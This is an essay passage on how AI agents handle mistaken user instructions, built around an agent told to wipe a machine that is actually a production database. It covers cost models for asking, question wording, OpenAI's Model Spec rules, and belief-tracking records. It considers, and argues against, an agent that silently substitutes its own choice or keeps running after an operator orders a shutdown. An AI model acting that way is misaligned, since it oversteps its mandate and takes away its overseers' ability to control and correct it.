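Few researchers want agents to follow instructions extremely literally. Gabriel warns against this with the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Midas's mistake was failing to think through his wish. Dana's wish is sensible, but she has directed it at the wrong machine.

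An agent that followed intentions would avoid many mistakes that come from taking instructions too literally, but Gabriel points out that intentions can be misinformed. However well an agent understood Dana, it would still find that she intends to have atlas wiped. Her behaviour doesn't show what she wants either, because many different sets of preferences can explain it. She might have given the order because she wanted to clear the test machine and had confused two servers, or because she was a saboteur.

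*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also lists misinformed preferences among the reasons not to rely on what people choose, and raises the question of whether an assistant should consider only its user. Customers depend on atlas, so an agent has a reason to hesitate before wiping it even if the agent doesn't know what Dana is thinking.

Informed preferences seem to give the right answer, but the agent has to work out what they are. Gabriel notes that this means applying a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show. In practice, the agent would base the corrections on its own beliefs, so it would calculate what Dana would want if she shared them. If its records were wrong, it would mistake misinformed preferences for her informed ones. An informed Dana might also care about procedure and want boreas wiped only after someone had called her.

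### When a question is worth its cost

On Christiano's account, an aligned system also tries to do what its operator wants when deciding whether to ask a question. It considers how much the choice matters, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be.

Suppose that either atlas or boreas is the machine Dana needs wiped. Let p be the chance that she has named the wrong one. Wiping the wrong machine costs 1,000, in whatever units the company likes, and asking her costs 2. The expected costs are:

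- Wipe atlas, as instructed: 1,000p
- Wipe boreas instead: 1,000(1 − p)
- Ask, then wipe the right machine: 2

Asking has a lower expected loss than obeying if p is above 0.002, and a lower expected loss than wiping boreas if p is below 0.998. The agent should therefore ask unless it is at least 99.8% sure either way.

Now let L_A be the loss from wrongly wiping atlas, L_B the loss from wrongly wiping boreas, and c the cost of asking. Asking is best when:

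- c ÷ L_A < p < 1 − c ÷ L_B

| Situation | L_A | L_B | c | Asking is best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | between 0.002 and 0.998 |
| Both machines have recent backups | 10 | 10 | 2 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Either machine can restore itself in minutes | 3 | 3 | 2 | never |
| Dana is on a plane and the delay is expensive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
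| Only boreas has a recent backup | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | between 0.002 and 0.8 |

The backup and Dana's flight cases have the same range because it depends only on the ratio of the trouble of asking to the harm from a mistake. When undoing a mistake is about as much trouble as asking, asking is never best, and the agent should wipe whichever machine is more likely to be the right one.

Looking something up may be better than either obeying immediately or asking. Suppose p is only 0.001. Obeying then has an expected loss of 1, so asking, which has a loss of 2, is not worthwhile. But if checking the machine register has a loss of 0.1 and would reliably expose a mistake, the agent can check first and ask only if it finds a problem. It would then ask in one case per thousand, which adds 0.002 for an expected loss of 0.102. An agent should therefore check the register before a deletion even if it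 has no reason to doubt the instruction.

The calculation so far understates the expected loss from wiping boreas without telling Dana, because it omits the risk that she then sends atlas to the buyer. If d is the expected loss from leaving her mistake uncorrected, the expected loss from silently wiping boreas is 1,000(1 − p) + dp. If d is 50, this is at least 50 even when the agent is certain that Dana has the wrong machine, compared with a loss of 2 from telling her.

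### Asking in the right words

The figure of 2 depends on the answer revealing the mistake. If the agent asks, "Do you want me to wipe atlas?", Dana will say yes, because that is what she wants. The question repeats her own description, so her answer confirms that she gave the order but doesn't show whether she knows what atlas is. To reveal the mistake, the agent has to use a description that she doesn't yet connect with the machine.

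Let q be the chance that a question fails to reveal a mistake when there is one. If the agent asks and then obeys whenever Dana confirms the order, the expected loss is 2 + 1,000pq. The values of q below are invented. I set p to 0.5, so the expected loss from obeying without asking is 500.

| Question | q | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want me to wipe atlas?" | 1 | 502 |
| "Atlas is in use. Do you still want me to wipe it?" | 0.3 | 152 |
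| "Atlas is the production database, and boreas is the retired test machine. Which should I wipe?" | 0.01 | 7 |

Asking Dana the question in her own words is worse than not asking, because it takes her time and changes nothing. Some of the coding agents that Ruan and colleagues studied asked roughly this kind of question.

Frequent questions can also raise q. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, warns that constant requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. A user who has already approved dozens of these requests may approve the one about the production database without reading it.

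### The case against reinterpreting instructions

An agent that wipes boreas when told to wipe atlas is relying on its own view of the facts, which may be wrong. Perhaps the engineers moved the production database from atlas to boreas last night, Dana supervised the move, and nobody has updated the register. Her instruction would then be correct, and wiping boreas would destroy the data. An overconfident agent underestimates this risk. Suppose it puts p at 0.999, which gives wiping boreas an expected loss of only 1. If users are wrong in only 90% of the cases where the agent is that confident, the true expected loss is 100.

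Because the user and the agent can both be wrong, the agent has reason to tell Dana about the mistake it suspects rather than act on its suspicion. A developer could also limit the damage from overconfidence by having the agent cap its confidence at 0.99. At that level, wiping boreas would have an expected loss of 10, so the agent would always ask before switching machines in the original case.

A further objection is that users would lose control. People give precise instructions partly so that they know what the agent will do and anyone who later checks the logs can tell what it did. If an agent sometimes wipes boreas when told to "wipe atlas", Dana can no longer predict what her command will do. Strict obedience doesn't give her much control either, since she would choose the name in the command but not the loss of the company's data. But that is a better reason to tell her the facts than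 to choose for her. Once she knows that atlas is the production database, she can control both the command and its result.

The most worrying objection is that "what you really meant" can excuse any disobedience. An agent could justify departing from any instruction by attributing some mistake to the user, and the instruction would never count as evidence of disobedience. This would be especially dangerous with an order to stop. An operator might order a shutdown because she thinks the agent is malfunctioning, and the agent might conclude that she is wrong and that an informed operator would let it continue.

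Some claims about a user's mistake are easy to check, however. Dana can verify that atlas is the production database in a minute by looking at the machine, but she has nothing comparable to look at if the agent claims she would prefer something else on reflection. It therefore seems reasonable to let agents pause when they can show evidence of a specific factual mistake, but to have them stop immediately when ordered to and raise any doubts afterwards. Stopping is usually easier to reverse than continuing.

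But an agent that paused on every order until its own doubts were gone would have a veto over its user. Suppose Dana replies, "I know it's the production database. Wipe it anyway." She knows what she is wiping, so the agent can no longer hold back on the grounds that she meant something else. If it should still refuse, the reason is that she lacks the authority to destroy the company's data or that wiping it would harm customers.

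### OpenAI's rules for mistaken requests

OpenAI's published rules favour asking over silent correction. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, but never to pursue goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. In OpenAI's example, a user is having difficulties with a colleague, and the model may suggest what the user could say but must not message the colleague on its own.

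Several of the rules bear on Dana's instruction:

- **Suspected mistakes:** Models should lean towards asking for confirmation before any potentially costly action if the user may have made a mistake, or if an instruction seems out of line with what the user otherwise appears to intend.
- **Agreed scope:** Models must stay within the limits that the user has approved, even if going beyond them seems to be in the user's best interest. If Dana has approved only the wiping of atlas, the agent may not wipe boreas without asking.
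- **Side effects:** Models should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and should try to reduce the risk of irreversible ones, for instance by making a backup or doing a trial run.
- **Honesty:** By default, models should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. An agent that wiped boreas and reported only "Done" would break this rule.

The document's examples of mistakes are slips in a message, such as a missing "not" or contradictory details. Dana made no such slip, since she wrote exactly what she meant. Her case fits better under instructions that seem out of line with the user's intent, but the agent will notice the mismatch only if it connects atlas with the production database.

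Two passages complicate the rules. One lists a suspected mistake among the reasons an instruction does not apply, and says that models should typically ignore instructions that do not apply. Taken alone, that would allow an agent to drop Dana's order without telling her. The other says that models need not wait for approval before an action that a request logically requires. The order "wipe atlas" logically requires wiping atlas, so this passage alone would allow the agent to announce the deletion and proceed.

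OpenAI's ranking of its rules resolves most of this conflict, because it gives the instruction to ask about suspected mistakes the highest level of authority and the permission to proceed the lowest. But that instruction doesn't help when the agent suspects nothing. The rule about backups covers more cases because it applies to any irreversible step, whether or not the agent has noticed anything odd.

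OpenAI also says its models should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, a version of this calculation without numbers. They should look for the missing information in files or on the web before they ask. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted and unread newsletters cancelled. In the approved response, the model offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. This reduces the potential loss, which is sometimes easier than reducing the uncertainty.

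OpenAI updated the rules in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Dana's case would test how far such a rule extends, because "wipe atlas" depends on a false premise without stating it. If she had written "wipe atlas, the retired test machine", the agent could have corrected that premise. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the rules cover underspecified instructions, where an agent has to fill in details while carefully controlling its effects on the world. But Dana's order names exactly one machine, so it is not underspecified.

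The document describes OpenAI's aims, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet them. Liu and colleagues' audit likewise showed that warning an agent about a mistaken owner does not always change what it does.

### Keeping the user's description on record

An agent can ask Dana a good question only if it still has the information it needs to ask it. It can lose that information during a long task, because agents often summarise earlier work in notes or pass part of a job to another agent. Suppose an agent reads Dana's order, looks up atlas in the register and writes, "Dana wants the production database wiped." The note identifies the right machine but makes her mistake look like a deliberate order. An agent that later read only the note would have no reason to think she was confused.

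People who build knowledge graphs face the same problem. A knowledge graph is a database of short statements that link two things, such as "Moby Dick is a whale". Many graphs record who made a statement, and a standard label called owl:sameAs marks two identifiers as referring to the same thing. A program that uses this label to swap names inside "Lois thinks that Superman can fly" will produce "Lois thinks that Clark Kent can fly". Database researchers call this the Superman paradox, and it has discouraged them from letting programs reason about attributed statements at all.

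*Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (Vitali and Pasqual, 2026) proposes sorting attributed statements into "cognitive worlds". The statements in each world share a source and a kind of commitment, and the world's type determines what may pass between it and the established facts. The last column of the table applies these types to Dana.

| Type of world | Do established facts enter it? | Do its contents become facts? | Does the program reason inside it? | Possible use |
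|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | No | No | No | Dana's words, "wipe atlas" |
| Belief | No | No | Yes | Dana's belief that atlas is retired |
| Knowledge | No | Yes | Yes | The verified machine register |
| Conjecture | Yes | No | Yes | The agent's guess that she needs boreas wiped |

Treating an identity as one more statement, which holds only in the worlds that contain it, avoids the Superman paradox. The register contains the statement that atlas is the production database, but Dana's beliefs do not. The program can therefore conclude that the production database is at risk, but not that Dana believes the production database is retired. If somebody tells her what atlas is, the agent can add the identity to the world that represents her beliefs, and the program will then draw the conclusions that she could draw. Many of the children in the rattle study missed this second step.

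If a programmer assigned Dana's beliefs to the conjecture type, all the established facts would enter her world, including the identity, and the paradox would return. The same would happen if the programmer put the identity into what Vitali and Pasqual call the shared world, a store of background statements that the program copies into every world except the verbatim ones. A list of which names refer to which machines looks like background information that belongs there.

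Their prototype can also check a person's beliefs against the facts. In one example, Bruce believes that whales are fish, but the established facts are that whales are mammals and no mammal is a fish. The program marks Bruce's world as "delusional" but keeps the belief. In Dana's case, it would flag the conflict over atlas without overwriting her view. The program finds conflicts only if someone has specified which statements are incompatible, for instance that no machine is both retired and in production. The checks can be slow, so it runs them only on request. It also copies the same facts into many worlds, which could be inefficient in a large graph.

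Separate identifiers do not solve every problem. Kripke's Peter uses the single name "Paderewski" for a man whom he takes to be two people. A store with one identifier per name would record Peter as holding contradictory beliefs. It would need a separate entry for each way he thinks of Paderewski, with a note of how he acquired it. Dana's entry for "atlas" likewise needs a note of the ticket, since part of what she believes about atlas is information about boreas.

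A graph stores beliefs but does not work out what they are. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, address this with an explicit trace of what a person saw, believed and did. They want to prevent what they call perspective leakage, in which a model answers from its own knowledge of the situation instead of the person's. At each time t, the trace contains the state of the environment E, the person's observation O, belief B and action A:

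- O_t = Ω(E_t, u): the part of the environment that person u can observe
- B_t = Γ(B_{t−1}, O_t): the old belief, updated only with that observation
- A_t = π(G, B_t): the action that fits the person's goal G and current belief

The action then changes the environment, and the cycle repeats. To answer a question about the person, the model searches for the option consistent with the trace.

Claude Opus was the best single model with the method, averaging 95.9% on five sets of theory-of-mind questions. GPT-5.4 scored 72.6% when it answered directly and 23 points higher with the method. Telling a model to keep its own free-form ledger of observations, beliefs and goals was much less reliable than having a program maintain the record under fixed rules. The instruction raised GPT-5.4's score only to 77.7% and lowered the score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 51.9% to 37.8%.

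The high scores may not carry over to real users, because Qian and colleagues adapted the method to each set of questions. A rule such as "only observed changes update a person's beliefs" suits stories that state who saw what, but an agent working for Dana has no such record of what she has seen.

A trace of this kind can still lose her description. If the environment lists atlas only as "production-db", the trace has the same fault as the program with one record per machine. The function Ω therefore has to filter descriptions as well as events. For example, when Heinz looks at the die that is also an eraser, his observation should contain a die but no eraser.

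Combining the two approaches, an agent's record of Dana's request might contain the following:

- **Her words:** "Wipe atlas."
- **Her goal:** The machine that the company sold should contain no data when it leaves. (Source: her message.)
- **Her beliefs:** Atlas is the retired test machine. (Inferred from the ticket she cited.) The production database is another machine and should keep running.
- **The facts:** Atlas is the production database. (Source: the register, checked today.) The ticket describes boreas.
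- **Identities she is known to be aware of:** None on record.

An agent could use this record to find the right question with a fairly simple rule. Before any destructive action on a machine, it would look up the machine's other names and check whether the user wants to protect something listed under one of them. If so, and if the record doesn't show that the user knows both names refer to the same machine, the agent would stop and ask, using both names. Here it would find that Dana wants the production database to keep running, so it would ask about atlas and identify it as the production database.

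Dana may know about the identity even though the entry is "none on record", since she could have learned it from a colleague. The agent should treat the entry as a reason to mention the identity, and should update the record when she replies.
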